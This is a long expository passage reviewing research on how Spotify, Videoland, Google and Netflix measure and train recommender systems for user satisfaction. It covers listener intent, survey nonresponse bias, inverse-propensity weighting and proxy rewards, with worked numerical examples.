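Garcia-Gathright, St. Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Evaluating User Satisfaction with Music Discovery*, studied how people use Spotify to find music they don't know. They interviewed users, ran a survey and built a statistical model that estimates satisfaction from logged behavior. The interviews and survey showed that people behave differently depending on their goal. Some wanted to listen to the recommended tracks right away, while others used them as a starting point for exploring. Playing a recommended list to the end would be a success for someone in the first group. Someone in the second might leave after two songs to explore an artist's albums. That could be an even better result, even though it would look like an abandoned list in the log.

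Garcia-Gathright and colleagues found three kinds of information useful for estimating satisfaction, including the person's goal and how far they had departed from their usual behavior. Saving two songs is a lot for someone who normally saves one a month, but little for someone who saves ten a day. Kim and colleagues had similarly found that dwell time in web search was more useful when they compared it with normal times for similar pages.

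The last was the peak interaction with any single track. Suppose two listeners each get 30 recommended songs. One plays a single song 12 times and skips the rest, while the other plays 12 songs once each and skips the other 18. Both average 0.4 plays per song, but only the first has found a song they want to hear repeatedly. One such find may make a list of new music worthwhile.

The researchers also developed and validated simple metrics that Spotify could use to judge recommendations in live use.

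Purpose also matters in music search, even though the service can learn something about what the person wants from the query. *Search Mindsets*, by Li, Thom and colleagues, distinguished between focused and non-focused music searches. *Developing Evaluation Metrics for Instant Search Using Mixed Methods*, by Chandar, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, studied Spotify's search, which shows new results after every keystroke. Most of these result pages will get no click even when the search goes well, because the person is still typing.

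### Eight reasons for using the home screen

The most detailed Spotify study of listeners' purposes is *Jointly Leveraging Intent and Interaction Signals to Predict User Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Mehrotra, Lalmas and colleagues, 2019). A slate is a collection of recommendations with a common theme, such as recently played music, and Spotify's home screen shows several of them. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021) explains that scrolling through the slates can be a bad sign if someone wants to hear music quickly, but a good one if they want to browse.

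To find out what people wanted, the researchers first interviewed 12 users and drew up six possible reasons for using the app. According to *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024), they then invited a sample of three million users to answer two questions in the app, one about their satisfaction with the home screen and the other about why they were using Spotify that day. People could pick a reason from the list or write their own. An algorithm grouped the written answers, and the final list had eight reasons:

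- The home screen was simply the first thing the app showed.
- To get quickly to playlists or saved music.
- To discover new music to listen to now.
- To play music that suits a mood or activity.
- To find something specific.
- To find background music.
- To save new music, or follow new playlists, for later.
- To explore artists or albums more deeply.

Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke, who later repeated the study on a video service, report in *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (2023) that the sample covered iPhone users in the United States and that 4.5% responded. A third of respondents were very satisfied. The survey appeared when people returned to the home screen from another part of the app, so it would have missed anyone who found good music at once and put the phone away.

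The researchers linked about 200,000 judgments from 116,000 users to logs. For people who wanted their saved music quickly, the time they took to succeed and their dwell time were the most informative signals of satisfaction, but these signals were not informative for people who wanted background music. For those exploring an artist, saved and downloaded tracks mattered more.

### How pooling hides a strong relationship

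An invented example shows what happens when a platform ignores purpose. Suppose 200 people open the home screen to find saved music and another 200 open it to browse. In each group, half scroll a little and half scroll a lot. The table shows how many are satisfied.

| Purpose | Little scrolling | A lot of scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Find saved music | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Browse | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
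| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Within each group, scrolling is a strong sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, but across all 400 people its correlation with satisfaction is zero. An analyst who knows only how much someone scrolled can correctly guess whether they were satisfied 50% of the time, no better than chance. Also knowing the person's purpose raises that to 80%.

It matters how the model uses purpose. Logistic regression, the method behind YouTube's watch-time ranker, could simply add a term for it to the log-odds:

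log-odds of satisfaction = a + b × scrolling + c (depends on purpose)

The term c allows people with one purpose to be more satisfied on average than people with another. But half of each group is satisfied in the example, so c has nothing to explain and the model still does no better than chance. The effect of scrolling has to depend on purpose too:

log-odds of satisfaction = a (depends on purpose) + b (depends on purpose) × scrolling

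With scrolling coded as 0 for a little and 1 for a lot, b is about −2.8 for people who want their saved music and +2.8 for people who browse.

The pooled correlation also depends on how common each purpose is. If three times as many people wanted saved music as wanted to browse, 65% of those who scrolled a little would be satisfied, compared with 35% of those who scrolled a lot. Scrolling would then look bad overall, and a team that redesigned the home screen to reduce it might help most listeners but make browsing worse. If Spotify later attracted more people who like to browse, the correlation could disappear or change sign even though nobody's tastes had changed.

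### Sharing information between purposes

Lalmas and Mehrotra describe three ways of predicting satisfaction. The first was a global model, fitted to all sessions together, with purpose as one of its variables. It did little better than random guessing, and even worse when purpose was left out. The second fitted a separate model for each purpose and predicted satisfaction much better. This is what one would expect if the same behavior meant different things for different purposes, as in the example.

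Separate models have a drawback, which is that a rare purpose leaves little data to learn from. The third approach, a multilevel model, deals with this by assuming that the effects for different purposes vary around a common average. It pulls each purpose's estimate toward that average, and pulls hardest where there is least data:

estimate used = w × (purpose's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average over purposes)

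w = (variance between purposes) / (variance between purposes + squared standard error)

Suppose a signal's average effect is 0.5 and its true effects vary between purposes with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a rare purpose, the estimated effect is 2.0 with a standard error of 1. Then w is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and the model uses 0.8. For a common purpose with the same estimate but a standard error of 0.1, w is about 0.96 and the model uses 1.94, very close to the original estimate.

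The multilevel model improved accuracy by over 20% over the global model. It also beat seven of the eight separate models, by 4% to 14%, and roughly matched the eighth. Lalmas and Mehrotra don't specify whether the 20% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If the global model was right about half the time, a relative gain would raise accuracy to about 60%, and a percentage-point gain would raise it to about 70%. Either way, knowing the listener's purpose helped considerably, but the model would still have been wrong about many sessions.

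The size of the gain is uncertain. Bénédict and colleagues point out that the original study gave no margins of error. The study also made up for its small number of dissatisfied users by adding extra examples of them to the data. If near-copies of one session ended up in both the training and the test data, the models would have looked more accurate than they were.

### A weaker result for video

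Bénédict and colleagues tested the same idea on Videoland, a Dutch video service with about a million users. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they surveyed people who had spent seven seconds on its home page. Only 3% responded, and 2,632 answered both questions. Respondents could pick several purposes and picked 2.18 on average. The researchers divided the purposes into "decisive" ones, such as continuing a series, and "explorative" ones, such as looking for something new.

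Behavior again differed by purpose. People who wanted to continue watching something used the page's features least but watched a lot. People looking for something new viewed many trailers and used many features, but didn't watch more than others. For most decisive purposes, more searching was associated with lower satisfaction. People browsing by genre were also less satisfied when they had to search, but were happy to spend time reading descriptions of series.

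Knowing users' purpose improved prediction much less than it had at Spotify. When the researchers tried to predict who would give a rating of four or five, the standard model was right 81% of the time with or without purpose, because it predicted that practically everyone was satisfied. When they tried to predict who would give the lowest rating, adding purpose raised accuracy from 87% to 92%. They concluded that purpose matters at least for dissatisfied users.

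Even that is weak evidence, because the published error rates imply that only about 6% of sessions got the lowest rating. A model that never predicted dissatisfaction would therefore have been right about 94% of the time. A fairer test is how well the model identified dissatisfied sessions. When it included the listener's purpose, it identified 20% of them, down from 26%, but 28% of its predictions of dissatisfaction were correct, up from 16%. The margins of error on these figures are wide.

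The study may also have been too small, or its models too simple, to find a stronger effect. Its multilevel model gave each purpose a different baseline but assumed that each behavior had the same effect for every purpose, so it couldn't have detected the reversal in the scrolling example. The separate models could have, but some were trained on only a few hundred sessions. The survey itself may have changed what people did. One of the purposes on the list was adding something to a watchlist, and people who saw that list bookmarked three times as many titles per session as users in general. Or people who use watchlists may have been more willing to answer.

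A platform that wants to use a person's purpose in its recommendations rarely knows what that purpose is. Bénédict and colleagues cite research at Pinterest, a site for collecting images, which found that a simple model can predict purpose early in a session. But in the scrolling example, a platform that guessed the purpose correctly three times out of four would predict satisfaction correctly 65% of the time (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%), down from 80% if it always knew the purpose. It also couldn't rely on scrolling to guess the purpose, because if it assumed that everyone who scrolls a lot is browsing, it would count the people who can't find their saved music as satisfied.

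### Varied listening and retention

Purpose may also help to explain a finding about who stays with Spotify. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, measured how varied people's listening was. They used data on more than 100 million subscribers, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. An algorithm had placed every song in a 40-dimensional space so that songs that often appear on the same playlists were close together. The researchers scored each listener by how similar the songs they played were to the center of their own listening:

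score = average over plays of cos(angle between the song and the listener's center)

Listeners with scores near 1, called "specialists", play very similar songs, while generalists have lower scores. Suppose a listener plays two songs equally often and the songs are equally far from the origin. If the songs' vectors are 20 degrees apart, each is 10 degrees from the center and the score is 0.98. If they are 90 degrees apart, the score is 0.71. The measure was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart.

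Anderson and colleagues then checked whether tens of millions of people who had subscribed in July 2018 were still active a year later. They compared people who had played similar numbers of songs. Among the least active, specialists left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and generalists at a rate 5 points above it. Among highly active users, the rate was 3 points above the average for specialists and 7 points below it for generalists. Generalists on the free service were also more likely to start paying.

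The songs people found for themselves were nearly always more varied than those they heard through Spotify's recommendations and curated playlists. Users whose listening became more varied over the year also began to rely less on Spotify's selections. Together with the retention figures, this suggests that recommendations could increase listening in the short term while making people more likely to leave later.

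But the retention study is observational, and Anderson and colleagues say that varied listening and staying with Spotify could both be signs of a keen music lover. Someone who uses Spotify for exercise, dinner parties and getting a child to sleep will listen to varied music and have three reasons to keep paying, even if variety itself has no effect. People may also use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want to explore, in which case the recommendations wouldn't be narrowing their taste.

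The study also didn't measure how satisfied listeners said they were. As at Netflix, people may keep subscribing for the catalog even if they find the recommendations poor.

### When plays and skips both rise

Anderson and colleagues ran one randomized experiment, but it tested ways of ranking songs, not the effect of variety on retention. For a week, 540,000 users of the free service got one of three versions of decade-themed playlists. One version favored popular songs and another favored songs close to the listener's usual taste. The third used a neural network trained to predict which songs people would play to the end. The researchers used plays as a proxy for satisfaction and skips as a proxy for dissatisfaction.

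| Change in ranking | Listeners | Plays | Skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| From popularity to taste | Generalists | +10.0% | +4.7% |
| From popularity to taste | Specialists | +25.7% | +2.9% |
| From taste to neural network | Generalists | +1.8% | +0.9% |
| From taste to neural network | Specialists | +1.3% | −9.8% |

In three of the four comparisons, the indicators of satisfaction and dissatisfaction both rose, partly because people who listen longer have more chances to skip. When the ranking changed from popularity to taste, skips per play fell by about 18% for specialists (1.029/1.257) and 5% for generalists (1.047/1.100). By that measure, ranking by taste was better for both groups.

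Even skips per play are hard to interpret without knowing why people were listening. A generalist sampling songs from the 1970s may have enjoyed skipping through them, while someone who wanted background music for a party would not have. Spotify also limits how many songs free users can skip per hour, so some may have put up with songs they would otherwise have skipped. Ranking by taste got people to play more songs in the experiment, but no survey measured whether they were more satisfied.

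### Letting listeners state their purpose

Spotify doesn't appear to have published another comparison of purpose, behavior and survey answers since 2019, although its researchers have continued to look for short-term behavior that predicts long-term outcomes. Research at Deezer, another music service, found further evidence that purpose affects behavior. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) reports that when people explore unfamiliar music, the popularity of the tracks they choose, and how typical those tracks are of their genre, vary with how much discovery they want. The researchers suggest that a service could use these patterns in streaming data to infer a person's interest in unfamiliar music.

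Spotify has also begun to let people say what they want, through a feature that it says builds a playlist from a written request and the person's entire listening history. One suggested request is for an artist the listener has rarely or never heard, with an overview of that artist's songs and the five the listener is most likely to enjoy placed first. A skip is easier to interpret after a request like that because Spotify knows the person is trying something new. But people who write requests probably have a clearer purpose than those who just press play, so what Spotify learns from them may not apply to everyone else.

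## Google corrects survey bias and trains on predicted satisfaction, 2020 to 2025

Few people answered the surveys at Spotify and Videoland, and response rates were even lower at Google. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial recommender whose users answered roughly 2% of surveys. Google's data suggested that people who answered differed from those who didn't, so the researchers changed how they trained the model that predicts satisfaction. Some of the researchers later used predicted satisfaction to train a recommender.

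Google's researchers don't name the recommender in either paper. It may be YouTube, because the later experiment starts from a method Google developed there.

### Who answers

The platform offered surveys uniformly to all users, and each survey asked the user to rate one item from their recent history. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates rose with satisfaction, so a model trained on the answers would learn mostly from satisfied users.

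They can't have measured this for individual people, because nobody knows how those who ignored the survey would have answered. They presumably compared groups, such as items with different average ratings. Suppose cooking videos get higher ratings and more survey responses than prank videos. A model given the type of video each person watched can correct for that. Correction is much harder when happy viewers of a prank video respond more often than unhappy viewers of the same video.

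An earlier study of music ratings found signs of this harder problem. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked users of Yahoo's online radio service how often they rated the songs they heard. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

The researchers also asked each person to rate ten random songs. Far fewer of these ratings were high than of those the same people had given while using the service. Part of this gap arose because the service played songs that people were likely to enjoy. When someone rated the same song both times, the two ratings usually agreed, so people weren't simply harsher in the study.

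### Giving rare answers more weight

An ordinary satisfaction model learns by making its errors on the answered surveys as small as possible. Christakopoulou and colleagues divided each error by the probability that this person would answer a survey about this item:

loss = sum over answered surveys of (1 / pᵢ) × error(sᵢ, ŝᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the answer, ŝᵢ is the model's prediction and pᵢ is the probability of an answer. This is inverse-propensity weighting. If only one in 100 people would answer in a given situation, the one who does represents all 100.

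In an invented example, people watch 1,000 videos of two types. Type A satisfies 90% of its viewers, and 3% of them answer the survey. Type B satisfies 40%, and 1% answer. The table shows the average results.

| Type | Views | Satisfied viewers | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 630 | 21 | 18.9 | 33.3 |
| B | 300 | 120 | 3 | 1.2 | 100 |

Users report satisfaction in 84% of the answers (20.1 of 24), but they were actually satisfied with 75% of all views (750 of 1,000). With the weights, the 18.9 satisfied answers about type A count as 630 and the 1.2 about type B count as 120, which add up to the correct 750.

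A model that could learn each type perfectly would predict 90% and 40% even without weights. But real models have limited data, so they fit some types of views better at the expense of others. Without weights, training would favor type A, which accounts for 70% of views but 88% of answers.

### How the network learns who will answer

The platform has to estimate each person's probability of answering. Christakopoulou and colleagues used one neural network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads use the same numerical descriptions of the user, the item and the context, such as the device and the time of day. One predicts the survey answer and learns only from answered surveys. The other predicts whether the person will answer and learns from every survey the platform showed. Training weights the satisfaction error by the inverse of this predicted probability and minimizes the sum of the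 two heads' losses.

With 49 ignored surveys for every answered one, the response head was hard to train. The researchers discarded ignored surveys until the two kinds were equally common, then adjusted the predictions to match the true rate. This method trained faster and was more accurate than using the unbalanced data. A standard adjustment multiplies the predicted odds by the share of ignored surveys kept, here 1/49. A prediction of 60%, or odds of 1.5, then becomes odds of 0.031, or a probability of about 3%.

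Large weights also make the estimate sensitive to individual answers. In the example, each answer about type B counts for 100 of the 1,000 views, so if one of those three people had answered differently, the estimate would change by 10 percentage points. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore clipped the weights, using the inverse of the 25th percentile of predicted response rates as the maximum and the inverse of the 75th percentile as the minimum.

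Clipping makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the bias. If the limits in the example were 40 and 80, the weight for type A would rise from 33.3 to 40 and the weight for type B would fall from 100 to 80. The weighted estimate would be 79%, so the correction would remove only a little over half of the error.

### When the weights fail

The calculation in the example works because satisfied and dissatisfied viewers of the same type are equally likely to answer. If satisfied viewers of each type were instead twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, and the overall response rates stayed at 3% and 1%, about 95% of the answers about type A and 57% of those about type B would come from satisfied viewers. The unweighted average would be 90%, and weighting would lower it to 83%, still well above the true 75%.

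The response head could not detect this, because it would learn the same 3% and 1% in both cases. The weights can correct for differences between kinds of users, items and contexts that the model has information about, but not for an effect of satisfaction itself on the decision to answer. Yet Christakopoulou and colleagues describe the problem as people being more likely to respond when they are more satisfied. Their method solves it only to the extent that the model's inputs explain both who is satisfied and who responds.

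A survey of US government employees suggests that this limitation can matter in practice. In *How many federal employees are not satisfied?*, Auerbach (2025) examined the 2022 survey, which about a third of eligible employees answered. Of those who answered, 31% weren't satisfied with their organization. The survey's official weights, which account for agency, age, sex, location and other known traits, raised the estimate to 34%. Auerbach's own method gave an estimate of about 20%.

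His method uses the timing of the answers. On the first day, nearly 35% of respondents were dissatisfied, but after six weeks the figure was just under 27%. One would expect this if dissatisfied employees were keener to answer and so gradually became rarer among those who had yet to respond. If 20% of all employees are dissatisfied and they are twice as likely as the others to answer on any given day, they should make up 33% of the first answers (0.4/1.2). By the time a third of employees have answered, the figure should be about 26%. Both are close to the actual figures.

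For his estimate, Auerbach assumes that dissatisfied employees' relative eagerness to answer doesn't change much over the six weeks. If he is right, weighting by known traits moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Unhappy employees also answered more often, which is the opposite of the bias at Google.

In other surveys, happier people seem more likely to answer. Lafférs and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, used differences between eager and reluctant respondents to estimate how nonrespondents would have rated their satisfaction with life. The correction lowered estimated satisfaction, though the researchers present it as an illustration of how sensitive the results are. A platform therefore can't assume which way the bias runs without studying its own users.

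### What the correction achieved

On past data, the weighted model made smaller errors for people who were unlikely to answer and did no worse for the others. But like YouTube's check of its own model, this test was limited because it used only answered surveys.

Christakopoulou and colleagues then ran a live test comparing recommendations based on the weighted and unweighted models. They sorted browser cookies into random buckets and grouped the buckets by response rate. People answered fewer than 0.84% of surveys in the lowest group and 2.6% to 4.8% in the highest. Unsatisfying engagement fell in almost all groups, with much larger drops where response rates were low, but rose slightly in the highest group. It fell significantly overall, but the researchers don't give the size of the drop.

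Successful weighting should produce this pattern, because it improves predictions for people who rarely answer surveys, possibly while making them slightly worse for people who often do. But the researchers don't explain how they measured unsatisfying engagement among people who hardly ever answer. Because the buckets were random, some of the differences in their response rates may also have been due to chance.

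TikTok later used the same kind of weights to train a survey model and adjust the survey results of its A/B tests, as Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe in *USM*.

### A change can alter who answers

Adjusting A/B tests matters because random assignment doesn't remove nonresponse bias. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but the change the platform is testing can affect who answers the survey, so respondents in one group may differ from those in the other.

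Google researchers Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated such a test 5,000 times, each time with 10,000 users. Each user had one trait that made them more likely to be satisfied and another that made them less likely. The new version of the product didn't affect anyone's satisfaction, but it made users with more of the first trait more likely to answer the survey. Response rates were about 15% for the new version and 9% for the old one. Among those who answered, satisfaction was 7 percentage points higher with the new version.

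Inverse-propensity weighting removed little of the error. Even when the researchers could observe both traits perfectly, it left an average error of 5.7 points. Accurate weights should in principle have removed that error, and the researchers don't explain why it remained. Another method used the traits to predict how each person would have answered. Its errors averaged out to almost zero, but half of its estimates were wrong by more than 6 points. Each simulated test had only about 750 answers for the new version and 450 for the old.

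Weighting was much more accurate when it estimated the effect only on people who received the change and answered the survey, with an average error of 0.8 points. But when the researchers could observe the traits only indirectly, the average error grew to 33 points, although half of the estimates were still within about 3 points of the truth. Yildiz and colleagues suspect that extreme predicted response rates caused the worst errors, a problem that clipping is meant to limit.

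This bias can make engagement and satisfaction falsely appear to rise and fall together across experiments. Suppose a new feed gets people to watch more and also makes enthusiastic users more likely to answer surveys. Watch time and average ratings would both rise, even if nobody was happier. A platform can check for signs of this by comparing response rates between users with the new feed and users without it, but equal rates don't prove that the same kinds of people answered.

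### Similar viewing, different ratings

Google's later paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), includes one of the largest published comparisons of engagement and satisfaction for individual items. It analyzes more than two million interactions that users rated from one to five. At a 2% response rate, collecting that many ratings would take about 100 million surveys. The paper compares the ratings with the completion ratio, the time someone spent on an item divided by its full length.

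The median completion ratio rose with each step up in rating. This item-level agreement is consistent with Goodrow's claim about YouTube. But completion ratios varied widely among interactions with the same rating, and people with similar completion ratios gave very different ratings. The researchers note that viewing behavior may not show whether someone found an item misleading or useful, or whether it had longer-term value for them.

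They don't give a correlation coefficient, so we can't tell how much knowing the completion ratio improves a guess about the rating. The data also come only from people who answered the survey. If viewers who quit a video in annoyance usually ignore the survey, the link between completion and satisfaction could be stronger among all viewers than among those who answered.

The team's work on predicting ratings gives a better idea of how useful viewing time is. They judged each model by how well it scored satisfying interactions above unsatisfying ones. A model that used only the seconds someone spent on an item did worse than one that used only the item's identity. But adding viewing time to the item's identity and creator improved the predictions considerably.

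A model given only the user's history and context did as well as one given the item, its creator and the time spent. This may be because some people rate almost everything highly, or because the platform was already better at choosing items for some users than for others. Combining both kinds of information worked best.

### Predicted satisfaction as a reward

Christakopoulou and colleagues used their predictions to train a candidate generator, the part of a recommender that picks a shortlist for the ranker. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat choices that bring a higher reward. The team built on a method called REINFORCE, which Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, their account of a system in use at YouTube. In simplified form, each past recommendation changes the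 network by

change ∝ (π / β) × R × (direction that makes this item more likely)

R is the reward that followed the recommendation, including some credit for what the user went on to watch. π is the probability that the new system would recommend the item to this user, and β is the estimated probability that the older systems would have done so. Dividing by β, another form of inverse-propensity weighting, stops the system from favoring items just because older systems recommended them often.

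Instead of rewarding engagement alone, the team multiplied it by predicted satisfaction:

R = engagement × predicted probability of a four- or five-star answer

The platform needed predictions because only about one in several thousand interactions came with a survey answer. Christakopoulou and colleagues added a second head to the network, which they call an imputation head, to fill in the missing answers. This head uses what the rest of the network has learned about users and items from the far larger engagement data. During training, errors in the satisfaction predictions adjust only this head, so the few survey answers can't disrupt the rest of the network. The team trained the generator on engagement alone until the imputation head was accurate enough to use.

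Most of the answers were four or five stars, so a model could have been right most of the time by predicting that everyone was satisfied. To prevent this, the team gave three to five times as much weight to answers of one to three stars, then adjusted the predictions to match the actual share of satisfied answers. That share includes only people who answered the survey. The team cites the 2020 work on response rates but doesn't describe using its weights here. If satisfied people were more likely to answer, a predicted satisfaction of 75% would be too high for viewers in general.

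### Why multiplying wasn't enough

Multiplying engagement by predicted satisfaction reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't produce a statistically significant rise in satisfied engagement. Christakopoulou and colleagues concluded that the reward had to distinguish more sharply between highly satisfying items and less satisfying ones. They kept the usual reward for items with predicted satisfaction above 0.75 and set it to zero for items below that.

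Invented numbers show the difference.

| Video | Minutes watched | Predicted satisfaction | Plain reward | Reward with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 15 | 20% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fair | 14 | 70% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Excellent | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 |

A system that used only watch time would choose the poor video. Multiplying by predicted satisfaction removes most of that video's reward, which is why unsatisfying engagement falls. But the fair video still gets a higher reward than the excellent one, because its extra four minutes outweigh its lower rating. Most items on the platform already had a better-than-even chance of satisfying the user, so the choice was often between a fair video and an excellent one. With the cut-off, the fair video gets no reward, and the system no longer learns to recommend it.

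Another of the team's results supports this explanation. Raising predicted satisfaction to a power greater than one, which also widens the gap between fair and excellent, worked slightly better than plain multiplication. Squaring it in the example gives the fair video a score of 6.9 and the excellent one 9.0. Once the cut-off was in place, a higher power did not significantly improve the results further.

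The explanation is incomplete because the team doesn't publish the formula for satisfied engagement. If it were minutes multiplied by the probability of satisfaction, the plain reward would already target it, and the fair video would count for more than the excellent one. The metric may give extra weight to very satisfying items. Alternatively, small differences in the head's predictions may have been mostly noise, which a cut-off would partly remove.

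A fixed cut-off could also cause problems for people who rarely give more than three stars. Most of what they watch may fall below 0.75 and earn no reward, so the system would learn little about which of those items they liked best. The team doesn't report results for different kinds of users.

### The month-long test

For over a month, Christakopoulou and colleagues tested the new candidate generator with the cut-off against one trained on engagement alone. They kept the same randomly assigned traffic in the test throughout to measure longer-term effects.

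| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |

The team had reported the same results years before the 2025 publication, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, a 2021 workshop paper that it posted online in 2022.

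The changes are small, but the platform was testing only one of several candidate generators, and the ranker still chose among items from all of them. The team hadn't trained the imputation head on likes, dislikes or dismissals, so the improvement in these measures suggests that the head had learned something about what people enjoy, beyond how they fill in surveys.

The team doesn't report whether total engagement rose or fell. If satisfied and unsatisfying engagement together make up the total, we can work out what would have happened for different starting shares:

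change in total = (1 − u) × 0.23% − u × 0.93%

Here u is the share of engagement that was unsatisfying before the change. Total engagement rose by about 0.11% if u was 10%, fell by about 0.12% if u was 30%, and did not change if u was about 20%. So the results show that a platform can increase satisfaction by training on it, but not whether people also spent more time on the service.

The team also doesn't report response rates for the two groups or margins of error for the star ratings. Some of the change in ratings could come from a change in who answered the survey, as Yildiz and colleagues' simulation showed.

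### When the metric is also a prediction

The two engagement figures at the bottom of the table are the team's main live results. Like YouTube's valued watchtime, they combine logged engagement with a model's predictions of how satisfied users were. Christakopoulou and colleagues call the predicted scores "ground truth", but the scores are estimates of what people would have answered.

The team used a separate model for this, whose design and inputs differed considerably from those of the imputation head. This reduces the risk that the recommender would improve its results by exploiting quirks in its own predictions. But if both models learned from the same kind of survey answers, they could make the same errors. For instance, if people disappointed by misleading videos seldom answer surveys, both models might overestimate how satisfying those videos are.

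In the team's live tests, rewarding the predicted chance of a four- or five-star answer worked better than rewarding a predicted star rating. The researchers think this may be because the model behind the metric was also trained to predict that chance. If so, part of the advantage came from matching the metric better rather than from making people more satisfied.

Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, examined what happens when analysts judge experiments by predicted outcomes. Predictions can mislead if a change affects the actual outcome in ways they don't capture. In one example, Chen took data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hid most of their purchases and predicted them from earlier behavior. Estimates that relied on the predictions were off by about 25% on average, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 7% of the time. A statistical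 check designed to catch such problems flagged one in only 11% of trials.

Analysts can use real answers to correct the predictions. In the simplest version,

corrected effect = effect on predictions for all users + (effect on real answers − effect on predictions, both among users who answered)

Suppose predicted satisfaction rises by 0.23% among all users. Among survey respondents, it rises by 0.30%, but the satisfaction they report rises by only 0.20%. The predictions overstate the improvement in that group by 0.10 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.23% gives a corrected effect of 0.13% for all users.

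The correction assumes that the people who answered the survey are a random sample of everyone in the experiment. A platform can choose at random whom to survey, but if only 2% respond, the people who answer have largely selected themselves.

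## Short-term measures chosen to predict retention, 2021 to 2026

Platforms can measure retention for every user from their logs, whereas surveys cover only the users who answer them. Netflix had long judged its A/B tests partly by retention, and in the 2020s Netflix, Google and Spotify all tried to train their recommenders to increase long-term use. Training on retention itself is impractical, so the companies looked for short-term behavior that predicts it.

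### Why retention makes a poor training signal

People are slow to change how often they visit a platform. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed 2 million occasional visitors to a very large Google recommendation platform. Five months later, about 2.3% had become frequent visitors. In a ten-month window, those who became frequent visitors took 15 weeks on average to do so. A recommender trained on this outcome would be learning from recommendations that were months out of date.

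A/B tests can also end before a ranking change has had its full effect. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop reported that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the remaining effect halves each month, a two-week test measures only about 29% of the long-run effect.

Retention also depends on many other things, so the effect of one recommendation is tiny. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) compare estimating that effect to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. If one excellent recommendation raised the chance that a Netflix member stays from 98% to 98.01%, detecting the increase would take about 15 million randomly chosen members who got the recommendation and 15 million who didn't, by the formula used earlier for Netflix's tests.

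Even when someone stays, it is unclear which recommendation led them to stay. Maystre and his Spotify colleagues describe an imaginary listener who finds a podcast through search, sees it again in later recommendations and is still listening 60 days later. The first recommendation may have been valuable only because later ones reminded the listener of the show. Different teams run search, the home page and playlists, and each usually optimizes its own immediate results.

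### Netflix's proxy rewards

Netflix's solution is to give each recommendation a score based on what the member does with that title. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call this score a proxy reward and give a simple example:

r(user, item) = f(play, completion, thumb)

The recommender learns from past data to choose titles with high rewards. The simplest reward is 1 if the member plays the title and 0 if not. Pan and colleagues consider this a strong baseline, but warn that optimizing for it too heavily promotes clickbait.

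The function f is unspecified, so the weights in this example are invented. A play adds 1 point, finishing the title adds 3, a thumbs-up adds 2, and a thumbs-down subtracts 5. If a member spends three weeks finishing a series and then gives it a thumbs-down, the reward is −1. If a member finishes a film and gives it a thumbs-up, the reward is 6. A reward based on plays would be the same for both, and one based on watch time would be higher for the series.

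Cunningham and colleagues report a common view among platforms that actions requiring more time, effort or intent are stronger predictors of retention. A long comment tends to predict retention better than a short one, and bookmarking and following are also good signs. But platforms find it hard to estimate exact weights, because experiments can test only a few combinations and comparisons between users reflect differences between the people as well as the effects of their actions.

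Some of the feedback Netflix uses to calculate its recommender's reward arrives late. A member may watch a few minutes of a show on the first day and take weeks to finish it. If Netflix waited for all the feedback before training, the recommender would be out of date and particularly bad at recommending new titles. Netflix therefore predicts the missing feedback and trains the recommender on the prediction.

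Suppose a member has watched one episode, and a model predicts a 40% chance that they will finish the series, a 10% chance of a thumbs-up and a 2% chance of a thumbs-down. With the invented weights, the reward is 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.02 × 5, or 2.3. If they watch four more episodes over the next week and the chance of finishing rises to 80%, the reward rises to 3.5.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions depend entirely on feedback Netflix has already observed. This approach lets engineers define the reward as a simple function of thumbs and completions, and use a separate model to infer what early viewing patterns imply. They can also try to adjust for biases in who gives feedback, as Google did with survey answers.

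### Better predictions, worse results

Steck and colleagues described a problem in which a model predicts better on past data but does no better, or worse, in an A/B test. Pan and colleagues still often see this, and they say the usual cause is a reward that isn't fully aligned with long-term satisfaction.

Suppose two titles have proxy rewards of 2.0 and 2.5, but their true values to the member are 2 and 1. A weak model doesn't distinguish between them and recommends each half the time, for an average reward of 2.25 and an average value of 1.5. A stronger model always recommends the second title, which raises the average reward to 2.5 but lowers the average value to 1.

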